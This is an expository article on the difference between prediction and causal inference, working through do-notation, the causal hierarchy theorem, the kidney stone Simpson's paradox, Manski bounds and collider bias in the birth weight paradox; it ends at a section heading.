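# Why a predictive model trained on observational data does not show what causes what

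## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

A predictive model is a function fitted to data so that it estimates an outcome Y from a set of features X, for cases like those in the data. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of death, and lenders use them to estimate a borrower's risk of default. The data are usually observational, meaning that nobody assigned the values of X by design. Causal inference, a related branch of statistics, deals with what would happen to Y if somebody changed X. In general, the output of a predictive model does not answer that question, although people often treat it as if it did. Using a larger dataset or a better model does not solve this problem.

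*Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes predicting Y after observing X = x from predicting Y after setting X = x. For example, rain and wet pavements are correlated, so someone who sees a wet pavement in the morning has good reason to think that it rained overnight. But hosing down a dry pavement does not make rain any more likely.

Statisticians write the observing version as P(Y | X = x), the conditional distribution of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. They write the setting version as P(Y | do(X = x)), the interventional distribution that Y would have if an outside action set X to x for everyone. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions* that conditioning narrows attention to some of the cases without changing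 the system, while intervening changes the system, and other variables often change as a result.

### What training estimates

Training a model means choosing parameters that make its average loss on the data small. The loss is a penalty for the distance between the model's output c and the outcome y. Two common losses are squared loss and log loss, also called cross-entropy. Squared loss is (y − c)². Log loss applies to outcomes coded 0 or 1, and equals −log c when y = 1 and −log(1 − c) when y = 0.

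Fix one value x of the features and look for the single output c that does best across all the cases sharing it. Under squared loss the expected penalty splits into two parts:

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The variance does not depend on c, so the best output is the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x]. Under log loss, the expected penalty is −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), where p = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Its slope in c is (c − p) / (c(1 − c)), which is zero only at c = p. For an outcome coded 0 or 1, the conditional mean equals p, so the two losses have the same best output.

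*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives the example of a hundred patients with the same symptom, 90 of whom have a certain disease. A flexible enough model trained on those hundred ones and zeros with squared error or cross-entropy will output 0.9. Raising the error to the fourth power would instead give about 0.68. With the hinge loss, according to the one-page note *Population minimizers of different loss functions*, the minimizer is only the more likely of the two classes. For all of these losses, the target depends only on the conditional distribution of Y given X.

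According to Miller and colleagues, a real model misses its target for two reasons. The dataset is finite, so the frequencies in it differ from the true probabilities, an error that vanishes with unlimited data. The model may also be too simple to represent the conditional mean exactly, in which case training brings it as close as possible, as measured by the loss. Collecting more records and building a bigger model therefore both push the output towards the conditional mean. In the example, that is 0.9, the share of ill people among patients who came in with the symptom. A doctor might instead want to know how the disease would respond if a drug suppressed the symptom. The loss does not include that quantity, so a better fit brings the output no nearer to it, except by luck.

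### Replacing an equation

Stating the doctor's question precisely takes more than a probability distribution. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable, specifying how that variable arises from its direct causes and chance. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by four parts: background variables U, whose values are set outside the model; observed variables V; an equation v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i) for each observed variable, where pa_i are its direct causes, or "parents", among the other observed variables; and a probability distribution over U. The arrow works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left, so reversing it gives a different model.

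A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no cycles. It does not specify the form of the functions relating causes to effects.

The observational distribution comes from drawing values for U, running the equations in order, and repeating. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the runs in which the equations produced X = x. The interventional distribution comes from the same procedure after the do-operator replaces the equation for X with X ← x, leaving the other equations and the distribution of U unchanged.

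Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this distinction with two dice, where X is their sum and Y is the first minus the second. When the sum is two, both dice must show one, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose that the person reporting the sum announces "two" whatever the dice show. The equation for X becomes X ← 2, but the dice are unaffected. Y is then zero whenever the dice match, which happens in one throw out of six, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

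The assumption that an action replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged can fail. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out that being assigned a drug may affect recovery differently from being forced to take it against one's religious objections. In other cases, it is unclear which action the notation stands for. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic example in *Causal Inference*, a review of the competing formal frameworks. A person can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, and we wouldn't expect all three to have the same effect on the heart.

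### The same terms with different weights

Suppose that the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it, so that the background variables are independent of one another. The observational distribution is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(v_1, …, v_n) = Π_i P(v_i | pa_i)

An action on X removes one equation, and so it removes one factor:

P(v_1, …, v_n | do(x)) = the same product without the factor for X, with X = x everywhere else

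In the truncated factorization, which textbooks also call the g-formula, the factors for the variables not acted on stay the same because the action does not change the processes that generate those variables.

Now take the simplest case in which it matters. Z is a confounder, a common cause of X and Y, and X may also affect Y. The observational distribution is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z). Striking out P(x | z) and summing over z gives the interventional answer, which can stand next to the ordinary conditional probability:

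P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two lines contain the same terms P(y | x, z) and differ only in the weights. Prediction weights each group by its share of the cases that had X = x, while calculating the effect of an action uses its share of the whole population. By Bayes' rule, P(z | x) equals P(z) multiplied by P(x | z) / P(x), a ratio that depends on how people came to have X = x. If X = x was equally likely at every value of Z, the ratio is one and the two lines agree. A randomized trial makes this true for every possible Z, including those nobody thought of, because chance decides who gets X.

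Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented population to show how much the answers can differ because of the weights. A quarter of the people have a natural resistance to some disease. Doctors do not observe the resistance, but they tend to prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else.

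| | Resistant | Not resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with the drug | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Survival without the drug | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of the whole population | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share of those who took the drug | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Share of those who did not | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Among people who took the drug, 74% survive, and among those who did not, 32% do. A predictive model whose only feature is the drug would output these figures, and they would be accurate for new patients as long as doctors kept prescribing the same way. The order reverses when each type of patient is weighted by its share of the population. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Current prescribing does better than either, with 44% surviving, because doctors give the drug mostly to people it helps.

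We can get the same 25% and 40% without measuring resistance. Because the doctors reacted to blood pressure, it is enough to compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group, then average over the whole population. Statisticians call this adjustment. Pearl's back-door criterion uses the causal graph to test whether a given set of variables is suitable for adjustment. Adjusting for an unsuitable variable, such as a collider (a variable that two others cause), can create an association where there was none. However, the criterion requires a causal graph from some other source, and the next example has no third variable on record.

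### Three models for one table

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and they agree 80% of the time. In a large dataset, both are 1 in 40% of cases, both are 0 in 40%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement makes up 10%. At least three structural causal models produce these proportions.

| Model | Equations | Y = 1 among cases found with X = 1 | Y = 1 if an action sets X to 1 |
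|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X is a fair coin flip; Y copies X 80% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | Y is a fair coin flip; X copies Y 80% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hidden common cause | U is a fair coin flip that nobody records; X copies U; Y copies U 80% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value | 0.8 | 0.5 |

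Setting X to 1 replaces the equation for X. If X causes Y, the equation for Y still takes X as its input, so Y is 1 in 80% of cases. If Y causes X, a coin flip still determines Y, so Y is 1 in half of cases. If a hidden common cause U determines both, Y is also 1 in half of cases, because Y depends on U and not on X.

Any predictive model trained well on this table will output 0.8 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0. Its average log loss will be 0.50 and its average squared loss 0.16, on both training data and fresh data, whichever of the three models generated them. Testing on held-out cases is the standard check on a predictive model, but it cannot distinguish the three models here because the held-out cases come from the same table. A billion more cases would give the 0.8 to several decimal places but would not help choose between 0.8 and 0.5.

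An experiment can quickly show whether X causes Y. If X is set to 1 in a few dozen cases, it will usually be clear whether Y equals 1 in about four-fifths of them, as expected if X causes Y, or in about half, as expected if it does not. Background knowledge can also rule out some explanations. If X comes before Y, Y cannot be the cause, but a hidden common cause is still possible. *Causal Inference* makes the same point about parents' income and their children's income at age 50. The parents' income clearly comes first, but any number of unrecorded factors might affect both.

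A treatment can also have an effect when it is uncorrelated with the outcome in the observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues give a case in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent and each has probability 1/2, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4. The population consists of four equally common types. One type recovers only with treatment and ordinarily never gets it. The other three fare the same with or without it. An analyst who saw the records might well conclude that the treatment was useless.

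### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these small examples are typical. They sort questions about a system into Pearl's three layers. The associational layer covers what one sees, such as P(Y | X). The interventional layer covers what happens when one acts, such as P(Y | do(X)). The counterfactual layer covers what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently, given what did happen. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the last two with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling heads instead of tails is zero, because either call wins half the time. The counterfactual effect, given that you called heads and lost, is $10,000.

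For a given model, one layer collapses into the layer below it if every other model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the upper one. If the interventional layer collapsed into the associational layer, a complete description of the observational data would be enough to answer every question about the effects of actions. The causal hierarchy theorem states that such collapses almost never happen.

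"Almost never" has a technical sense here. Each structural causal model over a fixed finite set of variables can be encoded by the probabilities it assigns at all three layers, and the encoded models fill a region of an ordinary many-dimensional space. The models for which any collapse occurs have volume zero in that region, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region has probability zero of being one of them. The word "almost" is needed because there are a few exceptions between the top two layers. For example, if Y copies a coin flip X, experiments on X settle the counterfactuals.

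Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every structural causal model, some other model fits the same observational distribution but gives a different answer about the effect of some action. If the variables in the original model affect one another, the proof constructs a second model in which they don't, and a single hidden background variable accounts for every correlation, as the hidden common cause does in the coin example. If no variable in the original affects any other, the proof adds an effect that the observational data do not reveal, as in the case of the four types. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same result by a different method. The observational distribution therefore never determines every interventional quantity, though in some models it may determine some of them.

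*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs families of models with n variables in which a constant number of bits can encode the answers to all observational questions, but the number needed for interventional questions grows with n². Infinite observational data would not reduce this difference. These are worst-case families, chosen to make the difference large, so the result does not estimate how much causal information an ordinary dataset lacks.

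The theorem concerns inference without assumptions. It does not prove that nobody can learn causes from observational data, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves warn against reading it that way. In the drug example, the table and a causal graph together were enough to calculate the effect. The graph made this possible by excluding rival models, which it could do only because it contained information that the table lacked.

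Some statisticians doubt that causal inference needs its own formal tools. *Position* (2025) argues that probabilistic modelling is sufficient, and treats the effect of aspirin on headaches by writing down "the joint of everything" and applying the usual rules of probability. Pearl, by contrast, has said that he once believed probabilities could express causal knowledge but had to give up the idea. The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because a joint distribution of everything must still cover both what would happen under the action and what happened without it. Somebody has to specify how the two relate, and records of X and Y alone cannot supply that link.

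### What makes an effect identifiable

Most studies aim to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if nobody were: E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]. In the drug example it is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, whereas the predicted outcome is 0.42 higher for treated patients than for untreated patients. In the coin example it is 0.6 if X causes Y and zero in the other two models.

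*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identifiable, relative to a set of admissible models, if any two models in the set that agree on the observational distribution also agree on that quantity. If all three coin models are admissible, the average treatment effect is not identifiable. An analyst who admits only models in which X comes first and has no common cause with Y gets an identifiable effect of 0.6, while one who admits only models in which Y comes first gets an identifiable effect of zero. Both calculate correctly from the same data, and they disagree only because they started with different assumptions. Identifiability also assumes that the observational distribution is known exactly, so estimating the effect from a finite sample is a further problem.

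The statistician Donald Rubin, extending Jerzy Neyman's work on randomized experiments, expressed the same ideas in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without, and only the one that matches the treatment the person received can be observed. In this notation, P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y(x), and the average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0).

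Causal inference can be treated as a missing-data problem. In the coin table, half the cases had X = 1, and cases with both X = 1 and Y = 1 make up 40% of the total. We don't observe Y(1) for the other half, where it could be 0 in every case or 1 in every case. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.4 and 0.9. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.1 and 0.6. The average treatment effect could therefore be anything from −0.2 to +0.8. This range includes zero, and more records of the same kind would not narrow it.

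Researchers disagree about whether observational data can themselves supply the missing assumptions. Those working on causal discovery try to recover parts of the causal graph from patterns of independence in the data. They assume faithfulness, meaning that variables that look independent are so because of the structure of the graph, not because two effects happen to cancel exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues consider such assumptions arguably mild. *Causal Inference* argues that causal discovery is impossible because its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data, and no finite sample, however large, comes near that limit. The dispute does not affect the coin table, where X and Y are dependent in all three models and the data contain no other pattern that could distinguish the models.

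Most applied work relies on two other assumptions. No unmeasured confounding means that, within groups sharing the same recorded covariates, who gets X is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Overlap means that every such group contains cases at every value of X. If X is also a well-defined treatment and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, the average treatment effect is identifiable and equals the weighted sum over Z from the confounder example. An analyst can check overlap, at least roughly, by counting cases. Stith and colleagues note that the assumption of no unmeasured confounding cannot be tested in practice, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of how people came to have the X they had.

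## Kidney stone treatments: a confounder that was measured

Kidney stones are mineral deposits that can lodge in the urinary tract, and surgeons sometimes have to remove them. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing them in 1,052 patients. In open surgery, the surgeon exposes the kidney and takes the stone out. In percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery, the surgeon removes it with a telescopic instrument through a small cut in the skin. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later.

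Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and keyhole removal in 289 of 350 (83%). Keyhole removal was also cheaper, at an estimated £1,861 per patient against £3,500. A predictive model whose only feature was the treatment would output success probabilities of 0.78 and 0.83. A hospital manager who mistook these for the effects of the two operations would stop offering open surgery.

*Confounding*, a web article on the study, also gives the results by the size of the stone:

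| | Open surgery | Keyhole removal |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery has the higher success rate for small stones and for large stones, but the lower rate overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association found in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* opens with an example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, although the treated patients have a higher recovery rate among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%).

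As in the drug example, each overall rate weights the groups by their shares among the patients who had that treatment:

Open surgery: 0.931 × (87/350) + 0.730 × (263/350) = 0.78

Keyhole removal: 0.867 × (270/350) + 0.688 × (80/350) = 0.83

About three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, while about three-quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones. With either operation, the success rate was 18 to 20 percentage points higher for small stones than for large ones, whereas the choice of operation changed it by only 4 to 6. The difference in stone size between the groups was therefore enough to hide the difference between the operations. According to *Confounding*, the groups differed because doctors tried to avoid open surgery, which risked complications, unless the stones were very large.

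### The back-door criterion

On this account, the causal graph has three arrows: stone size → treatment, stone size → success, and treatment → success. The direct arrow from treatment to success represents the effect that a patient or a hospital wants to know. A second path goes from treatment back to stone size and then to success. This path would produce an association between treatment and success even if the two operations worked equally well.

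Pearl calls a path of this kind, which starts with an arrow into the treatment, a back-door path. As *The Effects of Interventions* defines it, a set of variables Z satisfies the back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if it meets two conditions:

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, meaning something that X affects directly or through other variables;
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X.

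Adjusting for a common cause or an intermediate step on a path blocks that path. A collider blocks its path as long as nobody adjusts for it or its descendants. Stone size satisfies both conditions of the back-door criterion, because the operation cannot change how large the stone was beforehand and size is the common cause on the only back-door path.

When Z satisfies the criterion, P(y | do(x)) equals the weighted sum that the truncated factorization gave for a single confounder, Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), which textbooks call the adjustment formula. To apply it, start with the stone sizes of all 700 patients. Small stones account for 357 of them, or 0.51, and large stones for 343, or 0.49. Then use these shares as the weights for both operations:

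P(success | do(open surgery)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

P(success | do(keyhole removal)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

The estimated effect of choosing open surgery is thus a gain of 5.4 percentage points, whereas the unadjusted comparison showed a loss of 4.6.

Weighting the patients gives the same answer. Each patient's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a patient with that size of stone would have the operation they had, which statisticians call the propensity score. Of the patients with small stones, 24% had open surgery, so each of those counts as about four patients. Of the patients with large stones, 77% had it, so each of those counts as about 1.3. The 81 successes with small stones and 192 with large stones then count as about 332 and 250, which together are 83% of the 700 patients.

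The criterion can be met without a record of everything that influenced the choice of treatment. *The Effects of Interventions* has an example in which socioeconomic status affects both a person's weight and whether they take a drug, while weight affects recovery. Nobody recorded socioeconomic status, but adjusting for weight is enough because the only back-door path passes through weight.

Based on the success rates for each stone size, using keyhole removal for small stones and open surgery for large ones would succeed in about 80% of cases, the same as the hospitals' actual mix of treatments. Using open surgery for everyone would succeed in 83%, but would cost about £1,600 more for each patient with a small stone and expose more people to the complications of major surgery. The doctors' preference for keyhole removal when stones were small was therefore reasonable, even though open surgery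 had the higher success rate for both sizes.

The study recommended a third treatment, which breaks up stones with shock waves from outside the body. It succeeded in 92% of patients and cost the least. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) lists its results by stone size, and it did better than both operations for small stones (98%) and for large ones (81%). The treatment still did best after adjusting for size, so an unadjusted comparison can point in the right direction, but we need the adjusted figures to know whether it does.

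### What the adjusted figures assume

The calculation needs overlap, which means that some patients with each size of stone had each operation. These data have it. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports the 24% and 77% given above, both well away from 0% and 100%. If doctors had never used open surgery on small stones, the formula would be missing the success rate for that combination. A predictive model would still output a number for it, but it would be extrapolating from large stones.

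Overlap shrinks as patients are divided into finer groups. Loukas and Chung separate the open operations by type, and only 13 of the patients who had one type had small stones. Those 13 patients' results get about half the weight in any adjusted rate for that type of operation. With thousands of covariates, as in the advertising studies discussed later, hardly any two people match on all of them, so the analyst has to rely on a model to estimate the missing comparisons.

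The calculation also depends on correct stone sizes. Loukas and Chung leave out operations on the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder, because the original data lack stone sizes for them. Comparing their counts with the usual ones shows that this removes 43 open operations, all successful, which the usual table includes among the small stones. Without them, open surgery succeeded in 38 of 44 patients with small stones, or 86%, which is no better than the 87% for keyhole removal. The adjusted rates become 79% for open surgery and 77% for keyhole removal. Open surgery is then ahead only for large stones, so this well-known real example of Simpson's paradox depends on how those 43 patients are classified.

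Even with all 700 patients included, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 5.4-point difference runs from about −1 to +12, so the data are compatible with no difference between the operations. Adjustment removes the bias due to stone size, but not the uncertainty due to chance.

The hardest condition to meet is that there is no unmeasured confounding. *Confounding* suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a machine-learning paper that also uses the kidney stone data, points out that splitting the table improves the conclusion, but that nobody can fully trust it without being certain that every confounder has been included.

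Suppose such a factor raised the chance of success by about 19 percentage points, as much as having a small stone did. To cancel the advantage of open surgery, it would have to be nearly 30 points more common among open-surgery patients than among keyhole patients with stones of the same size. That is a big imbalance, but the data already contain a bigger one, since small stones were 52 points more common among keyhole patients.

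The calendar year may also be a confounder. The operations took place between 1972 and 1985, with open surgery in the earlier years and keyhole removal in the later ones, so anything else that changed over the period could have affected the results. If general hospital care improved, keyhole patients benefited from it, and the true advantage of open surgery is larger than 5.4 points. If surgeons were still learning the keyhole technique, the advantage of open surgery over keyhole removal by experienced surgeons is smaller. Adjusting for the year would not solve the problem, because overlap fails when surgeons did only one of the operations in a given year and there is nothing to compare it with. The dates also mean that part of the difference in stone size may reflect which patients the hospitals chose to operate on at all in the earlier and later years, rather than how doctors chose between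 the two operations for each patient.

A randomized trial would avoid these problems by running both operations over the same period and letting chance decide who got which. *Confounding* notes that the odds of getting each operation could even depend on stone size, as long as they didn't also depend on anything the analysts had not recorded. If the odds depended on stone size alone, the analysts would need to adjust only for that. But doctors would have to give up choosing the operation they thought best for each patient.

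### The same counts with a different cause

The table alone does not show that adjustment is correct. *The Effects of Interventions* uses the same counts for an imaginary drug, with the patient's sex in place of stone size. Adjustment is correct there too, because a patient's sex can affect whether they take the drug, but the drug cannot affect their sex.

Suppose the two rows of the table stood for something measured after the operation, such as whether the largest fragment left in the kidney the next day was small or large, and the counts stayed the same. Keyhole removal would then leave only small fragments in 77% of patients and open surgery in 25%, and patients with small fragments would be more likely to be stone-free three months later. The arrow would run from treatment to fragment size, so there would be no back-door path if nothing else influenced both the choice of operation and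 the outcome. Fragment size would also not meet the back-door criterion, because it is a descendant of treatment.

In that case the unadjusted comparison is correct, and keyhole removal is better by 4.6 points. Adjusting for fragment size would compare the operations as if both left the same fragments, which would ignore the main advantage of keyhole removal and wrongly favour open surgery. *The Effects of Interventions* makes the same argument using the example of a drug that works partly by changing blood pressure and a study that measures blood pressure at the end.

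*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of the subject, argues that the subtler point of Simpson's own paper was that the right analysis of the same numbers can depend on what the variables are. When estimating the effect of a treatment, an analyst can condition on causes but not on effects.

A third possibility is that the operation makes no difference. *Intro to Causality for Computer Scientists* (Ribeiro, 2023), a set of lecture notes, describes a model in which the god Zeus makes a single hidden decision that fixes each patient's stone size, treatment and outcome. Equations of this kind can reproduce the table exactly. If they were true, giving everyone the same operation would leave the success rate at 80%, the average for all 700 patients. This is absurd as a medical theory, but ruling it out takes knowledge of medicine, because it fits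 the counts perfectly.

So the same eight numbers are compatible with a gain of 5.4 points from open surgery, a loss of 4.6 points, or no effect. A predictive model would fit all three cases equally well, as with the coin table. Software that searches for reversals may not help either. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) notes that some automated methods for detecting Simpson's paradox look only for changes in the direction of a trend and ignore the causal structure behind it.

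### If nobody had recorded stone size

If the hospitals had not recorded stone size, the data would consist of only the bottom row of the table, and the analyst could not adjust for anything. Without further assumptions, the analyst could find only a range of possible effects, as in the coin example. Such ranges are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

Open surgery succeeded in 273 of the 350 patients who had it. If it had failed for all of the other 350, its success rate across all 700 patients would be 273/700, or 0.39. If it had worked for all of them, the rate would be (273 + 350)/700, or 0.89. The same calculation for keyhole removal gives 289/700, or 0.41, and (289 + 350)/700, or 0.91.

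The effect of choosing open surgery is lowest when its own rate is as low as possible and the rate for keyhole removal is as high as possible: 0.39 − 0.91 = −0.52. At the other extreme, it is 0.89 − 0.41 = +0.48. Open surgery might rescue nearly half of all patients or fail more than half of them. (These figures treat the 700 patients as the whole population, so they ignore sampling error, which would widen the range further.)

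This range is exactly 1 wide, as it was for the coin table, and the width is the same for any treatment with two options and a yes-or-no outcome. The reason lies in what we can learn from the record about each patient. The effect of open surgery on a patient counts as +1 if only open surgery would work for them, −1 if only keyhole removal would, and 0 if the choice makes no difference.

| What the record shows | Patients | Possible effect of open surgery |
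|---|---|---|
| Open surgery, success | 273 | 0 or +1 |
| Open surgery, failure | 77 | −1 or 0 |
| Keyhole removal, success | 289 | −1 or 0 |
| Keyhole removal, failure | 61 | 0 or +1 |

Each patient's effect has two possible values, one unit apart, so the possible values of the average effect also span one unit. The highest is (273 + 61)/700 = +0.48, and the lowest is −(77 + 289)/700 = −0.52. The range always includes zero because every patient's effect could be 0. Without data, the average effect could be anywhere from −1 to +1. Observing the outcomes halves that range but can never establish that a treatment helps or harms.

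Recording stone size would not narrow the range by itself. If an analyst calculated the bounds separately for small and large stones and then averaged them, every patient would still have the same two possible effects, so the result would again be −0.52 to +0.48. The range shrinks to the single estimate of +0.054 only when the analyst also assumes no unmeasured confounding.

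## Smoking and low birth weight: when adding a variable creates bias

The kidney stone comparison needed to adjust for stone size because stone size was a confounder. Many recorded variables are not confounders, and adding one of them to a model can make a correct estimate of an effect wrong, even while improving the model's predictions. A well-known example comes from research on smoking in pregnancy.

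In the 1960s Jacob Yerushalmy, an epidemiologist at Berkeley, compared the babies of smokers and non-smokers at similar birth weights. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* summarizes his findings. Among low-weight babies, those of smokers were less likely to die in the first four weeks. Smokers' babies were more likely to die among those above about 3,000 g, and also among babies of all weights combined. Yerushalmy suggested that smoking might indicate a certain type of pregnancy rather than cause harm.

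Sonia Hernández-Díaz, Enrique Schisterman and Miguel Hernán (2006) returned to the puzzle in *The Birth Weight "Paradox" Uncovered?*, using US records of births and infant deaths from 1991. Smokers' babies died in their first year at 1.55 times the rate of non-smokers' babies. Adjusting for birth weight reduced the ratio to 1.05, and among babies under 2,500 g, the usual definition of low birth weight, it was 0.79. If each ratio were a causal effect, smoking would raise infant deaths by about half, hardly affect them, and prevent about a fifth of deaths among low-birth-weight babies.

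### A second cause of low weight

Suppose that half of mothers smoke and that 10% of babies have a defect nobody records, which is equally common among smokers and non-smokers. A baby has low weight if its mother smoked or it has the defect. Its risk of death is 1%, plus 1 percentage point if the mother smoked, plus 20 points if it has the defect. Weight itself does no harm. Out of 2,000 births, we would expect:

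| | Weight | Babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, no defect | Low | 900 | 18 |
| Smoker, defect | Low | 100 | 22 |
| Non-smoker, no defect | Normal | 900 | 9 |
| Non-smoker, defect | Low | 100 | 21 |

Overall, 40 of the smokers' 1,000 babies die (4%), compared with 30 of the non-smokers' 1,000 (3%). Nothing affects both smoking and death in this example, so the one-percentage-point difference is the true effect of smoking. Among low-weight babies, however, 4% of the smokers' babies die, compared with 21% of the non-smokers'.

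Low weight is a collider, because both smoking and the defect cause it. If a light baby's mother did not smoke, the baby must have the defect. If she did smoke, her smoking already explains the low weight, so the baby is no more likely than any other to have the defect. Smoking and the defect are therefore strongly related among light babies, although they are unrelated among babies in general. Among light babies, a tenth of those whose mothers smoked have the defect, compared with all of those whose mothers did not. The defect is also much more dangerous than smoking.

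The comparison does not even give the effect of smoking on the light babies. If the mothers of the 1,000 light babies in the smoking group had not smoked, 900 of the babies would have had normal weight and a 1% risk of death, and the other 100 would have had a 21% risk. Thirty would have died instead of 40. More generally, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Collider stratification bias II* that estimates with this bias describe no causal relationship in any population, including the one studied.

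The reversal also occurs with less extreme numbers. With everything else unchanged, smoking looks protective among light babies whenever the defect adds more than about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of death. If smoking lowered the weight of only one in ten babies without the defect, 12.5% of smokers' light babies would die, still well below the 21% for nonsmokers' light babies.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist, has suggested that the hidden cause could be malnutrition or birth defects. Prematurity may also contribute, because smokers' babies tend to be small for their age rather than born early, so at a given low weight they are more mature on average than non-smokers' babies. Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith, two critics of causal graphs in epidemiology, preferred to attribute the puzzle to chance accidents in the egg, sperm or early embryo that lower birth weight and do far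 more damage than smoking. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, replied that this is the same explanation in more biological detail. They agreed with the critics that a graph cannot show whether the hidden cause exists or is strong enough. To assess that, researchers have to calculate what would happen if its effects were of various plausible sizes.

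The same crossover appears when researchers compare twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, or women with high blood pressure in pregnancy with women without it. These risks probably do not all protect small babies. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* (2025) describes a clinical example involving preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that includes high blood pressure. Preeclampsia raises the baby's risk of death, and doctors often deliver early because of it. But when an analysis holds early birth fixed, preeclampsia appears protective.

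Some researchers avoid the crossover by changing the denominator. They divide the deaths at a given week of pregnancy by all the fetuses still in the womb, and so still at risk, rather than by the babies born that week. A pregnancy then counts whether or not something has caused an early birth. According to *Towards a unified perinatal theory*, supporters of this approach regard the paradox as the product of a non-causal model, in which terms are chosen only for how well they predict.

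### What birth weight does to a predictive model

In the invented population, we can fit a regression that adds up a baseline risk and a number of percentage points for each variable. Here are three such models, with the average log loss of each:

| Variables in the model | Baseline | Smoking | Low weight | Defect | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 3 | +1 | | | 0.151 |
| Smoking, low weight | 1 | −17 | +20 | | 0.135 |
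| Smoking, low weight, defect | 1 | +1 | 0 | +20 | 0.121 |

Adding low weight improves the predictions. The second model's output equals the true death rate in each of the three groups it can distinguish: 4% for smokers' babies, 21% for light babies of non-smokers and 1% for the rest. The −17 helps a ward decide which newborns to watch most closely, because a light baby is much less likely to have the defect if its mother smoked. But reading the −17 as the effect of smoking would wrongly suggest that women expecting small babies should smoke.

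The 20 points for low weight are not a causal effect either. Making these babies heavier would not save any of them, because the defect causes the deaths and low weight is only a sign that a baby may have it.

An analyst who picks variables by their accuracy on held-out data would accept both additions, because the loss falls each time. But the smoking coefficient becomes wrong after the first addition and correct after the second, so a falling loss does not show whether the coefficient is biased. Choosing variables for accuracy brings in anything that helps predict the outcome, including consequences of the treatment and signs of hidden causes. Adjustment requires a set of variables that meets the back-door criterion, which does not depend on accuracy. Daniel and colleagues conclude that machine learning can help epidemiologists if the machine does the predictive modelling while people specify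 the effect of interest and the plausible assumptions about how the data arose.

### Mediators, colliders and M-shapes

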